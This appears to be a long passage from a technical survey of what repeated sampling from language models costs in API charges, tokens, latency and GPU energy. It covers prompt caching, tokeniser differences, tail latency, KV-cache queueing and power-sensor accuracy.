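Many users who draw repeated samples won't get this discount, because OpenAI doesn't cache prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens. A school mathematics problem is much shorter than that, so the user pays for its input in full N times. OpenAI calculates that for ten requests, a shared prompt of at least 221 tokens becomes cheaper if the developer extends it to 1,024 tokens.

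Each cache entry is stored on a particular machine, and OpenAI warns that more than about 15 requests a minute can spill over to other machines. A burst of 32 samples exceeds that rate. If ten identical requests arrive at once, there may be no finished entry for them to use, and OpenAI could charge all ten at the storing rate, which is 25% more than the price without caching. A developer can avoid this by sending one request first or by using OpenAI's "prewarm" request, which stores the prompt without generating an answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, DeepSeek caches prompts automatically, as OpenAI does, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon require some setup.

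Providers also charge by how soon the customer needs the answer. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Batch processing, for work that can wait, costs half as much, and Fast mode costs twice as much. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is a little cheaper. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists it at $4 and $20, in the same table as GPT-6 Astra's half-price rates of $5 and $25. When an input exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. A model that reads 30 answers of 10,000 tokens each would exceed that threshold.

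Here is what the two earlier examples cost on GPT-6 Astra, with a 2,000-token prompt:

| | 500-token answers | 5-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no caching | 4.5 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Ten samples, no caching | 45.0 cents | 20.3 cents |
| Ten samples, prompt cached | 29.3 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Ten samples, prompt cached, batch rates | 14.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

With caching, the ten five-token answers cost 2.25 times as much as one, although the GPU processes only 2% more text. Caching saves less on the longer answers, because output makes up 25 of the 29.3 cents.

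Reasoning tokens count as output, whether or not the user can see them. An answer with 200 visible tokens and 5,000 hidden ones costs 26 cents on GPT-6 Astra, excluding input, and ten such answers cost $2.60. Users must rely on the provider's count of the hidden tokens. Aun and colleagues cite several studies that found customers have difficulty detecting an inflated count.

### Why a bill doesn't measure work

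The price of reading a cached prompt only loosely follows the computation involved. It is 50% of the input price on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-4.1, 10% on GPT-5 and 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* attributes the steeper discounts to more efficient software and hardware. But Aun and colleagues estimate that a cached token can still cause more than half the work of a fresh one when the answer is long, so the output price must cover part of that work. Being charged the cached price also doesn't prove that the GPU reused stored data, because OpenAI states that its minimum storage time determines who is eligible for the lower price and doesn't guarantee reuse. Cached tokens still count in full towards a customer's limit on tokens per minute.

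The same text can cost four times as much depending on the service, from $25 per million output tokens in batch processing to $100 in Fast mode. The work per token also depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Aun and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no fixed charge per request can exactly match the operator's costs.

Charging by the token also gives providers a reason to generate more tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive with game theory. In its model, each provider decides how much computation to spend on a question, for example how many samples to draw for best-of-N. Users prefer the provider whose answer is worth the most to them after subtracting the price. Providers earn a fixed percentage on top of their costs, so more computation means more profit per question.

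The paper gives an example with two providers, each charging 25% more than its costs, and users who value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can be right 70% of the time at a cost of 25 cents, or 90% of the time at a cost of $1. The first setting leaves the user with $1.40 − $0.31 = $1.09 of value, and the second with $1.80 − $1.25 = $0.55. The other provider's best offer is worth 38 cents to the user, so the user stays with the first provider in both cases. The first provider therefore earns more from the expensive setting, 25 cents instead of 6, but the combined gain for user and provider falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

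Competition limits this waste but doesn't eliminate it. If users always choose the best value, the strongest provider spends as much on computation as it can while still offering more value than any rival could.

The paper also simulates a market for GSM8K questions with nine providers, each running a small Llama or Qwen model and choosing between 1 and 64 samples for best-of-N. Once no provider could gain by changing its choice, the typical number of samples was 16, and the market lost 16% of the total gain that the best choices would have produced. As a remedy, the paper proposes an auction in which each provider bids a price and an expected accuracy, and the user's payment depends on the quality delivered compared with the next-best offer. Under this auction, the winner drew two samples and the user paid about a quarter as much.

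This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show how real companies behave. The researchers chose the profit margin and the dollar value of a correct answer themselves, and in a second market with three reasoning models the loss was only 0.6%. They also assume that a provider's costs rise in proportion to the number of tokens. A server that generates samples together can produce extra ones at much lower cost, which would make them more profitable for the provider but less wasteful for society. The incentive concerns computation that the provider controls, such as the length of hidden reasoning, whereas users who choose N themselves can at least see how many samples they are ordering.

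### Whether a token is the same in every model

Token counts are also hard to compare between models, because each model family has its own tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism", for example, is nine tokens for early Llama models and five for Gemini and Grok.

Measurements of these differences vary considerably. In *OckBench*, a benchmark of how many tokens models need to solve problems, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran one model's complete answers through the tokenisers of several leading models. The totals differed by at most 10%. Aun and colleagues ran 16 tokenisers on the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages. On English text, the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) compared ten tokenisers on eight kinds of text, including essays, program code, web pages and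 financial tables. The number of characters per token varied by about 20 to 50% between tokenisers for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and long strings of digits.

The three results are compatible, since they come from different texts and different tokenisers. OckBench's answers cover mathematics, science and programming, and differences in individual passages can cancel out over a total. For such answers, 10% is a reasonable allowance for tokeniser differences. For other English text, a difference of 20% or even 50% between two models' token counts may come entirely from their tokenisers. Roberts and colleagues also found that the common rule of 0.75 words per token is too simple. Claude and Gemini exceed 0.75 on the 5,000 most common English words, DeepSeek and Mistral average about 0.6 on the 10,000 most common, and all of these models get only 0.35 to 0.45 on words picked at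 random from a dictionary.

The gap is much wider in some other languages. Aun and colleagues found that the highest token count across tokenisers was more than five times the lowest in Tamil and Khmer. Llama 3 needs 7.65 times as many tokens for Tamil sentences as for the same sentences in English, while Gemma 3 needs 1.47 times as many. For programming languages, the highest count was only 1.09 to 1.21 times the lowest.

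These differences matter when comparing one model with another, but not when comparing N samples with one sample from the same model. If a tokeniser produces five times as many tokens for Tamil, both P and L become five times larger, and the ratio (P + N × L) / (P + L) doesn't change. A Tamil speaker still pays more for every sample. The extra charge reflects extra computation, because the GPU needs a separate decode step for each token, however few letters it contains.

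### Verbosity is extra work

Models also differ in how much text they generate to reach the same answer. Du and colleagues tested 37 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 200 problems, in results updated in 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest setting solved 82.5% of the problems and generated 83,585 tokens per problem on average. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 82.0% with an average of 3,177 tokens, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 26.3 times as many. A tokeniser difference of 10% can't explain that gap, so nearly all of it is extra text that the GPU had to generate.

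The gap may be smaller on ordinary questions, because Du and colleagues kept the problems in each subject on which token counts varied most between models. Token counts also differed widely between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481, with nearly the same accuracy. Raising GPT-5.5 from its medium to its highest setting multiplied the tokens by 2.8 and improved accuracy from 86% to 90%.

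Verbose models often have cheaper tokens, so their answers may cost more or less than a terser model's. The 200 answers from GPT-5.4 at its medium setting cost $9.50 in total. The far longer answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $4.70, and those from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $12.60, even though Pro's price per token was less than a tenth of GPT-5.4's.

The same number of samples, N, can therefore produce very different amounts of text. In this test, one answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was as long as 26 answers from GPT-5.4, so comparing the two at N = 8 would give DeepSeek-V4-Flash a far larger token budget. Fixing the total number of tokens instead would avoid this.

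The right tokeniser depends on the purpose of the count. A model's own tokens are the right unit for estimating how much computation it used, because they determine the number of decode steps. For comparing how much two models write, it is better to use one common tokeniser or count characters, as Roberts and colleagues do when they compare how much text different models can take in. Neither method works for hidden reasoning, because the user never receives the text and has only the provider's count. A difference of 20% between two such counts could come from either the tokenisers or the models.

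## Latency: waiting for the longest sample

The total token count for N samples is the same however the software schedules them, but their waiting times add up only if they run one after another. If they run in parallel, the combined answer is ready when the last sample finishes, so the user mostly waits for the longest one.

### What latency includes

Latency here means the time from sending a question to having the final combined answer, including the time a scorer or reader model needs. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) measure it this way in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, timing the generation of all N samples and then the scoring, with both models already loaded into memory.

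Latency is easy to confuse with several other measures. Time to first token is the delay before an answer starts to appear. It matters to someone reading along in a chat, but a majority vote usually gives the user nothing to read until the software has counted the votes. Time per token is the delay between consecutive tokens in a sample. Throughput is the total number of tokens generated per second across all samples, and GPU-hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are in use. According to *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), chat services aim for a short time to first token and a short time per token, while offline jobs such as producing synthetic training data aim for high throughput.

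An experiment by Park and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, using one A100 GPU. They reported the total times and token counts, and the other figures are calculated from those by division.

| | One sample per problem | 32 samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 4,145 s | 21,561 s |
| Average time per problem | 138 s | 719 s |
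| Throughput | 89 tokens/s | 597 tokens/s |
| GPU-hours | 1.2 | 6.0 |

With 32 samples, the GPU generated about 35 times as much text in 5.2 times the time. Throughput improved almost sevenfold, yet each answer took five times as long to arrive. (The time per problem equals latency only if the problems ran one at a time, which the low single-sample throughput suggests.)

The length of the longest sample can't explain all of that delay. A single sample took about 11 milliseconds per token, and the software cut every sample off at 32,768 tokens. At that speed, a sample that reached the limit would have taken about six minutes, but the average problem took twelve. The rest must come from slower steps in a larger batch, or from samples waiting for a place on the GPU.

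### Sum against maximum

If the samples run one after another, the latency is the sum of their times. If they run together, it depends on how the duration of a step changes as samples finish. Xu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *TailSieve*, a system for generating large batches of answers during model training, give a formula for this. Let τ(b) be the duration of one decode step when b samples are running, and let L₁ be the length of the longest sample, L₂ that of the second longest, and so on. The time until the last one finishes is

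T = L₁ × τ(1) + L₂ × [τ(2) − τ(1)] + … + L_N × [τ(N) − τ(N−1)]

When samples run in parallel, the latency is the time the longest one would take alone, plus the slowdown each of the others causes while it is running.

Suppose four samples are 8,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens long. A step takes 20 milliseconds with one sample, and each additional sample adds 1 millisecond. Generating the samples together takes 160 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 166 seconds. Generating them one after another takes 14,000 steps of 20 milliseconds, or 280 seconds. The three shorter samples contain 43% of the tokens but add only 4% to the time the longest would take alone.

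The formula leaves out prefill, waiting for memory and the growth of the KV cache, so it describes a GPU with spare capacity. It may also explain why batching worked well in Kashaniyan and Jannesari's test with short answers, where eight samples took only 1.5 times as long as one.

### How long the longest sample is

In Park and colleagues' 115,200 samples on competition mathematics, wrong answers were much longer than correct ones, and samples that never reached an answer were longer still.

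| Outcome | Share of samples | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90.5% | 5,575 tokens |
| Wrong answer | 7.4% | 16,128 tokens |
| No answer | 2.1% | 31,319 tokens |

Most samples in the last row reached or nearly reached the 32,768-token limit. They are on average about 4.5 times as long as the average sample, which has 6,900 tokens.

If every sample had the same 2.1% chance of ending this way, independently of the others, at least one would appear in 1 − 0.979⁸ = 16% of groups of 8 and in 49% of groups of 32. A rough estimate of the longest sample follows from treating each sample as exactly as long as the average for its outcome:

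| Samples | Total tokens | Expected length of the longest | Chance that at least one gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 2% |
| 8 | 55,200 | 13,800 | 16% |
| 32 | 220,700 | 23,200 | 49% |

Generating 32 samples instead of one would produce 32 times as much text, but the user would wait for only 3.4 times as many decode steps. Sample lengths also vary within each outcome, so under the same assumption the longest sample would be somewhat longer than the table shows.

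But the assumption is wrong for any single question, because failures cluster on hard questions. MATH-500 supplied five-sixths of the model-problem pairs, and it is much easier than the AIME. On average, a group of 32 samples contains 0.7 without an answer in the pooled data, 2.7 on the AIME and AMC problems, and 9.4 for the small model Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME.

Suppose the failures are clustered, so that 5% of the questions cause all of them and each sample on those questions has a 42% chance of giving no answer. The overall rate is still 2.1%, but only about 5% of groups contain such a sample, whether the group has 8 samples or 32. The user waits until the length limit on almost all of the hard questions and on none of the others. The average latency is lower than the pooled estimate, but the worst waits are just as long, and they occur on the questions for which repeated sampling is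 most useful.

Xu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in sample length comes from the prompt by drawing eight samples for each of 64 prompts at several stages of a model's training. With Qwen3.5-2B, differences between prompts accounted for 65% of the variance in length and chance differences between samples of the same prompt for 26%. With Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 78% and 20%. Only the chance differences make one sample longer than the others for the same prompt. A hard prompt makes all of its samples long, so even a single sample would take a long time.

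### How samples of one question differ

Estimates of how much answers to the same question vary in length differ widely by task. *Scheduling LLM Inference* reports on 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chat conversations. On average, the 90th-percentile answer was 4.6 times as long as the median answer to the same prompt, and the 99th-percentile answer was 10.8 times as long. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found less variation on more constrained tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics, a typical answer's length was within about 11.5% of the median for its question. Some questions still occasionally produced a very long answer. In six examples from mathematics, programming and long-text tasks, the longest answer was 2 to 4 times the median. The two studies probably differ because of their prompts, since a chat message can often be answered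 in either a sentence or an essay.

The shape of the distribution determines how quickly the wait grows with N. In the simplest case, every token has the same chance of ending the answer. The longest of N samples is then on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

times as long as the mean, which is 2.7 times for 8 samples and 4.1 times for 32. The sum grows very slowly, so quadrupling N adds only half as much again to the wait.

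Real answer lengths can have longer tails. *Scheduling LLM Inference* proves that if the model sometimes gets into a stretch where the chance of stopping is close to zero, the probability that an answer exceeds n tokens falls roughly as C/n^α, for some constants C and α. About one sample in N then exceeds (C × N)^(1/α) tokens, so the length of the longest of N samples grows roughly as N^(1/α). With α = 2, quadrupling N doubles the wait. A limit on answer length stops this growth, but doubling the limit could nearly double the wait on questions where some samples never settle on an answer and run to the limit.

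### When the samples don't all fit

So far we have assumed that every sample stays on the GPU from start to finish. With long reasoning answers, this is often not the case. All N samples may fit at the beginning, but each one's KV cache grows with every token until the memory is full. The serving software then has to suspend some samples and delete their caches or move them off the GPU. When another sample finishes and frees memory, the software restores the cache of a suspended sample and resumes that sample.

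In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long samples spend in this queue. Their standard set-up draws 64 samples per question with the serving program vLLM on a single Nvidia GH200 with 96 gigabytes of memory. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking worked on a problem from the 2025 AIME, one sample spent about 40% of its total time waiting and 59% decoding. Samples for this problem were very long, averaging 35,300 tokens when correct and 42,500 when wrong.

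Waiting in the queue took an even larger share of the time when an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated 64 samples per problem on HMMT 2025, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Waiting took 1,526 seconds and decoding took 1,256. A single sample from that model took about 280 seconds on HMMT problems, so even without a queue, the 64 samples would have taken about 4.5 times as long as one, because decoding lasts until the longest sample finishes and each step is slower.

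The same study reports the latency of one sample and of a 64-sample vote on several benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Benchmark | Average tokens per sample | One sample | Vote of 64 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 28,300 | 184 s | 2,055 s | 11.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 22,700 | 145 s | 1,430 s | 9.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8,900 | 54 s | 252 s | 4.7 |
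| DivLogicEval (logic) | 8,700 | 49 s | 228 s | 4.7 |
| EquiBench (program code) | 7,800 | 41 s | 237 s | 5.8 |

The vote generated 64 times as much text in every row, but latency grew about twice as much on the two benchmarks with the longest answers as on the other three. Memory as the main constraint would explain this pattern, but longer answers also make it easier for one sample to be much longer than the others.

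These proportions are for 64 samples on one GPU. Eight samples on the same GPU might never have to queue, and the 64 could be split across several GPUs. Liang and colleagues warn that results may differ with other serving software or multiple GPUs.

The order in which a server processes its queue also affects the wait. *Scheduling LLM Inference* proposes starting the requests that are likely to be short first, and penalising those at risk of becoming very long. In its chat tests, this cut the time per token by a factor of 2.3 compared with the best alternative. But a vote cannot finish until the last sample arrives, so holding back long requests can delay the combined answer even if it speeds up the average request.

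Xu and colleagues designed their system for jobs that need every answer, so it does the opposite and sends the long requests to less crowded GPUs, where they run faster. In one example with 100 answers and two groups of GPUs, the best division sent four answers, including the two longest, to one group and 96 to the other, and both groups finished at almost the same time. Across five models and two kinds of task, dividing the questions this way made generation up to 1.67 times as fast as dividing them evenly. The system treats a question as probably long if it was still running at the end of the previous round, so the method works only when the same questions come up repeatedly. It also can't predict which of a question's N samples will be the slow one.

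### One long chain or many shorter ones

A user with a fixed amount of time can run one long chain of reasoning or several shorter ones in parallel. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on MATH-500 with the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1-32B. They controlled the length of the reasoning by making the model continue or stop at a chosen number of tokens.

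The single long chain reached 83.3% accuracy with about 2,500 tokens. A vote over parallel samples used about nine times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, but it finished 1.6 times as fast because the GPU generated 16 times as many tokens per second when the samples ran in parallel.

Their measurements also show what happens when the two are combined, by running several long chains in parallel and voting:

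| Reasoning length setting | One chain | Several chains in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 75.0% in 96 s | 79.4% in 97 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 83.4% in 158 s | 86.2% in 159 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 84.9% in 281 s | 88.3% in 285 s |
| 8,192 tokens | 85.4% in 420 s | 89.6% in 428 s |

At every length, the parallel chains added three to four points of accuracy and at most eight seconds. Several chains at the 2,048 setting were as accurate as one chain at 8,192 and took 38% of the time. The best choice depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in long reasoning, gained little from longer chains, so parallel samples were better for it even when compared by tokens instead of time.

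Speculative decoding, like parallel sampling, uses a GPU's idle arithmetic units. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that are consistent with its own probabilities. This shortens the wait for a chain without changing the quality of its answers. In the same study, it made QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times as fast. Combined with parallel chains, it brought s1.1-32B to 82.3% in 57 seconds, compared with 75.0% in 96 seconds for the plain single chain. Both techniques use the same spare capacity, so too much of either slows every step.

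The 1.6-fold advantage is likely to be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers fixed the reasoning length, so all parallel samples finished at about the same time. When the length varies, the vote has to wait for the longest sample, which may well take twice as long as the average in a group of eight. The paper also limits its claim to small and medium-sized hardware, from phones to workstations. A large server that handles hundreds or thousands of requests at once has no idle computing capacity for extra samples, so the number of tokens is a better guide to cost there.

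"Sequential" can also mean that the model writes a complete answer, reads it and then answers again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with independent parallel sampling, using Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems. With the same number of answers, parallel sampling was more accurate overall, although the sequential method gives the model more information to work with.

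The researchers tested three possible reasons for the gap. The first was that parallel sampling ends with a vote or a choice among answers. Adding the same step to the sequential answers narrowed the gap on programming problems but didn't close it. The second was that earlier answers make the prompt longer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% when they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of the question. The third, that the model explores less once it has seen an earlier answer, had the most support. Later answers resembled earlier ones more closely than independent samples resembled each other, and the model reasoned for much less time. With all its earlier answers in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash spent fewer than 2,000 tokens on average reasoning about a programming problem.

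Gu and colleagues measured accuracy but not latency. Each sequential answer has to wait for the one before it, so the user waits for the sum of the times. For the same number of answers, parallel sampling is thus usually both more accurate and faster, as long as the samples fit on the GPU. Sequential answers may still use fewer tokens, since the later ones are shorter. They also caught up in accuracy for two of the three models when the researchers told the model exactly which hidden tests its program had failed, which a user rarely knows.

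### Choosing by tokens and latency together

Since the cheapest method in tokens may be the slowest, Huang and colleagues propose giving each method a single score for each question:

score = accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × latency

The weights λ_T and λ_L express how much accuracy the user would give up to save a token or a second. A small neural network estimates the chance that a method will answer the question correctly. The system uses each method's average token use and latency on the training questions as estimates for the new question. It then picks the method and number of samples with the highest score.

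In Liang and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, voting over 64 samples raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 81.3% to 86.7% and added 1,285 seconds, or almost four minutes for each point gained. On GPQA Diamond, each point took about 86 more seconds. A user who will wait up to two minutes per point and doesn't mind the extra tokens should therefore vote on the science questions and take a single sample on the mathematics.

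Huang and colleagues tested their system, which chooses between majority voting, best-of-N and beam search, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by one step, has a second model score them, and continues only with the best. All partial answers wait for the slowest at every step, so the total wait is the sum of the slowest steps. This is at least as long as the slowest complete answer would have taken. Beam search was the most accurate method in these tests but used by far the most time and tokens. The system chose it often when time and tokens had low weights, and moved to lighter methods and fewer samples as the weights increased. For the same use of time and tokens, the system was more accurate than any fixed method.

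Using one average latency per method worked nearly as well in these tests as knowing the true latency in advance. This may not hold for long reasoning answers, because Xu and colleagues traced much of the variation in length to the question. The same voting method can take one minute on an easy problem and twenty on a hard one.

### What to report

A report of average latency should also include a measure of the slowest requests, usually P95, the time within which 95% of requests finish. *AgentR* (2026), which describes a workflow system that scores papers through OpenAI's API, gives both. Its 44 scoring calls took 25.4 seconds on average, with a median of 22.0, a P95 of 48.7 and a maximum of 58.1.

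A vote that waits for several parallel samples has a higher P95 latency than a single call. If F(t) is the probability that one sample finishes within t seconds, the probability that N independent samples all do so is F(t)ᴺ. The median wait for five parallel calls is therefore the 87th percentile of single-call latency, and for 32 it is the 98th. Estimating the P95 of a 32-sample vote from single calls requires their 99.8th percentile, which only about one call in 620 exceeds, so it is much easier to time complete votes.

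*AgentR* estimates that scoring five papers at once takes 53.3 seconds, the same as scoring one, because it assumes that every call takes the average time. This makes parallel work look faster than it is. If the slowest of the five calls takes 40 seconds instead of the assumed 25.4, the total is 68 seconds, and the speedup over scoring the papers one by one falls from 2.9 to 2.3. The estimate also leaves out queueing and rate limits.

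A latency figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the conditions of the measurement. These include the type, number and memory of the GPUs, the serving software, the length limit, N, the number of samples that could run at once, and the server's other traffic. Users of paid APIs can't see the hardware or the traffic, but they can record how many requests they sent at once and repeat the measurement at different times of day, which at least shows how much the latency varies.

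## How the energy of an answer is measured

Measuring energy requires a power sensor, whereas measuring latency requires only a clock. The researcher also has to decide which machines to include and what to divide the total energy by, and these decisions can change the result severalfold.

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment. Energy is power added up over time:

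energy = ∫ power dt ≈ Σ (power reading × seconds until the next reading)

Suppose a GPU draws 560 watts for the half second in which it processes a prompt and 270 watts for the ten seconds in which it generates the answer. It uses 280 + 2,700 = 2,980 joules, or 0.83 watt-hours. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly these power levels for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia's H200. Generating the answer draws less power because the arithmetic units are partly idle, but it uses most of the energy because it lasts much longer.

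A common shortcut is to multiply the duration by the GPU's maximum rated power. At the H200's 600 watts, this gives 6,300 joules for the example, more than twice the actual figure. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, found that such estimates were nearly always higher than real measurements, by a factor of up to 4.1. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, from Microsoft, reports that prominent public estimates overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times when their assumptions don't match the way providers run their servers.

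### Reading the energy counter

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a power sensor on the board, which programs can read through a library called NVML. One function returns the power in milliwatts, and another returns a running total of energy in millijoules.

To measure the energy used for a set of answers, a program loads the model and runs a few requests that it doesn't measure. It waits for the GPU to finish, then reads the energy counter. It sends the questions, waits for the GPU again and takes a second reading. The difference between the two readings is the energy used. The waiting, called synchronisation, is necessary because the main processor queues tasks for the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results. Without synchronisation, the program could take the second reading while the GPU was still working on the last tokens.

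With repeated sampling, the final energy reading has to come after the longest sample and any scoring have finished, which is also when latency ends. Zeus, an open-source library that the ML.ENERGY researchers at the University of Michigan use, takes readings at the start and end of a chosen section of code. According to PyTorch, it typically adds less than ten milliseconds.

The counter covers the whole GPU, so if eight samples run together, a program can measure the joules used by the batch but not by any one sample. Splitting the total equally, or in proportion to the samples' lengths, is a convention.

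Vellaisamy and colleagues did ten warm-up runs for each setting, then ten more, and measured energy over the last five. They used random tokens as prompts and made the model ignore its end marker, so every answer had the chosen length. This makes settings easy to compare, but it removes the differences in length between samples, which normally delay a vote until the slowest sample finishes. Measuring self-consistency therefore requires real questions and answers that end naturally.

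### How accurate the readings are

Yang, Adámek and Armour tested the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023). Where they had physical access to the GPU, they also placed a separate meter between it and its power supply. The built-in sensors were mostly within 5% of the true power, which is 35 watts on a GPU that draws 700 watts. Nvidia had promised an accuracy of 5 watts in its documentation.

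Each sensor's error was almost exactly proportional to the power, so it largely cancels out when a researcher compares one sample with eight on the same GPU. It doesn't cancel between GPUs, so if one sensor reads 5% high and another 5% low, two equally efficient GPUs will seem to differ by about 10%.

Timing can cause much larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only the last 25, so three-quarters of the GPU's activity is not measured. For one program that ran for 325 milliseconds on an A100, the reported power varied from 80 to 200 watts between runs.

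Yang and colleagues then measured nine ordinary workloads. When they ran each program once and used the readings uncorrected, the measured energy was off by 39% on average. They cut this error to 5% by repeating the program 32 times or for at least five seconds, and by discarding the first readings, which lag behind the true power. They also ran four separate trials and inserted short pauses, so that the 25-millisecond windows fell on different parts of the work.

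These gaps should matter less for text generation than for most programs, because decode repeats nearly the same step. An answer that takes several seconds gives dozens of readings, each probably typical of the time around it. A one-token answer is harder to measure. In one of Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model processed a 512-token prompt and produced its first token in 25 milliseconds, which could fall entirely between two windows.

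These experiments tested the power readings, not the running total. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) extends the warning to the running total, citing the same experiments. *MelT* (2026), which describes software for processing audio, compared the two and found they agreed within 1%. But both numbers come from the GPU's own electronics, so their agreement can't rule out an error in the sensor. To limit rounding errors, *MelT* also lengthened each run until the running total had increased by at least 30 of its smallest steps.

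External meters avoid these problems, but they need special equipment and are hard to install across a large cluster (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026). *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s. During one training run, the readings from Nvidia's own command-line tool kept jumping between a low and a high level. Jumps like these are visible in a plot of the readings over time but not in their average.

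### Warm-up, temperature and idle power

One reason to leave out the first requests after a model loads is that they include one-time setup work, and another is that the GPU's temperature is still changing. *Thermally Stable GPU Energy Profiling* (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, 2026) explains that a hotter GPU uses more energy for the same computation, so the length of a run and the pause before it both affect the result. If a researcher always measures eight-sample runs right after one-sample runs, the eight-sample runs start on a warmer chip and their measured energy is slightly too high. Alternating the order or waiting for the temperature to settle avoids this.

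A GPU also draws power when it is doing nothing. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* measured about 77 watts on an idle A100 and subtracts it:

net energy = measured energy − idle power × duration

The idle level also drifts between sessions, so the same paper compares two programs by measuring them back to back in one session. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a similar baseline with the model loaded but no work running. In their prefill tests, this baseline made up 61% of the energy when the GPU was underused and 28% when it was busy.

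Subtracting idle power can change how much energy extra samples appear to use. The table gives two recalculations of Kashaniyan and Jannesari's comparison on an A100, in which one sample took 5.26 seconds and eight took 7.64. The recalculations assume that their figures include idle power, that their GPU also drew 77 watts when idle, and that the rest of the server drew a constant 300 watts.

| What counts | One sample | Eight samples | Ratio |
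|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, without idle power | 191 J | 387 J | 2.0 |
| GPU, as measured | 596 J | 975 J | 1.6 |
| GPU and the rest of the server | 2,174 J | 3,267 J | 1.5 |

Any constant power a researcher adds moves the ratio towards the ratio of the waiting times, which is 1.45 here. The first row is for someone whose GPU runs all day anyway and who wants to know what the extra samples add to the electricity bill, and the last row is for someone who switches on a server just for this job.

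On a shared server, the energy of one answer also depends on the other requests in the batch. The ML.ENERGY benchmark sends the server a long queue of requests and measures only the steady state, when the batch is full. The energy per request is then

(steady-state energy / tokens generated in that time) × average tokens per answer

This measurement leaves out the start and end of the run, when the GPU has fewer sequences to work on. It approximates a busy commercial service well. A single user who draws eight samples on a private GPU will use more energy per token, because the batch starts with only eight sequences and shrinks as they finish.

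### From the GPU to the data centre

The measurement boundary is what an energy figure includes. The narrowest common boundary is the GPU alone, but a server also has processors, memory and fans. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measures all of these at the same time on a server with two Nvidia GPUs. Its software reads the energy counters of the GPUs, the Intel processors and the memory ten times a second, and reads the power of the whole system from sensors on the main board once a second. Without special meters, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) measures a whole rack of servers and matches the readings to prefill, decode and idle time, so a researcher can see how much energy prefix sharing saves.

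It is hard to estimate a whole server's energy use from GPU readings alone. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used regression, which fits a formula to past measurements, to predict the total from the GPU figure. The average error was 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model.

The widest boundary in regular use covers the data centre. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, applied it to text prompts in Google's Gemini app. They recorded power at the servers' power supplies and added up the energy of every machine assigned to the app, including those running the models that score, rank and route prompts. They then divided by the number of prompts. For May 2025, the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours:

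| Part | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (GPUs or Google's own TPUs) | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

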